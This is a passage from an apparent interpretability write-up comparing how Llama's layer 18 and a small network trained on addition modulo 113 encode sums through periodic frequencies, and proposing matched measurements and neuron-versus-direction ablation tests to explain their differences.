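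An unweighted average over all 14,336 neurons in Llama would probably be low too, since few of them have much to do with addition. The small network may also contain a group of orderly neurons that don't show up in its average. So the choice of neurons could explain the whole disagreement.

The networks might also really differ. A gated layer that only does addition can mix the terms of one frequency without any downside, but Llama's layer also handles many other texts, and mixing addition with unrelated tasks would cause interference. Width may matter too, since neurons with a second frequency become rarer in wider dense layers. Finally, decimal notation gives a fixed set of periods an advantage, while no frequency has a natural advantage modulo 113.

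The most direct test would apply the same measurements to both networks. For Llama, the analyst would run all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 1 to 100 and record the hidden vector of layer 18 at the last token. Averaging the vectors of pairs with the same a + b modulo 100 gives 100 averages over 100 pairs each, and the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 then fall exactly on frequencies 50, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1. This grouping merges sums that differ by 100, so any neuron that responds to the hundreds digit needs a separate check. The analyst could then scale each neuron by the length of its output vector and compare power-weighted scores for neurons, principal components and random axes.

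The other part of the test is an intervention. In each network, the analyst would keep the n most influential neurons, set the rest to their average values, and record how accuracy rises with n. The analyst would then do the same with the n most influential directions. Both the neurons and the directions should be selected using half of the number pairs, and accuracy should be measured on the other half.

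Llama's six periods require eleven directions, a sine and a cosine for each period except 2, whose sine is zero at every whole number. The 28 neurons suggest that even a circuit well aligned with neurons needs somewhat more neurons than directions. If gating generally rotates circuits away from the neurons, the gap should be far larger, with about ten directions doing what otherwise takes most of the layer's neurons. If only the small network has such a gap, training new versions of it with a wider layer, and others with unrelated tasks added, would show whether the narrow layer or the lack of other tasks is responsible.
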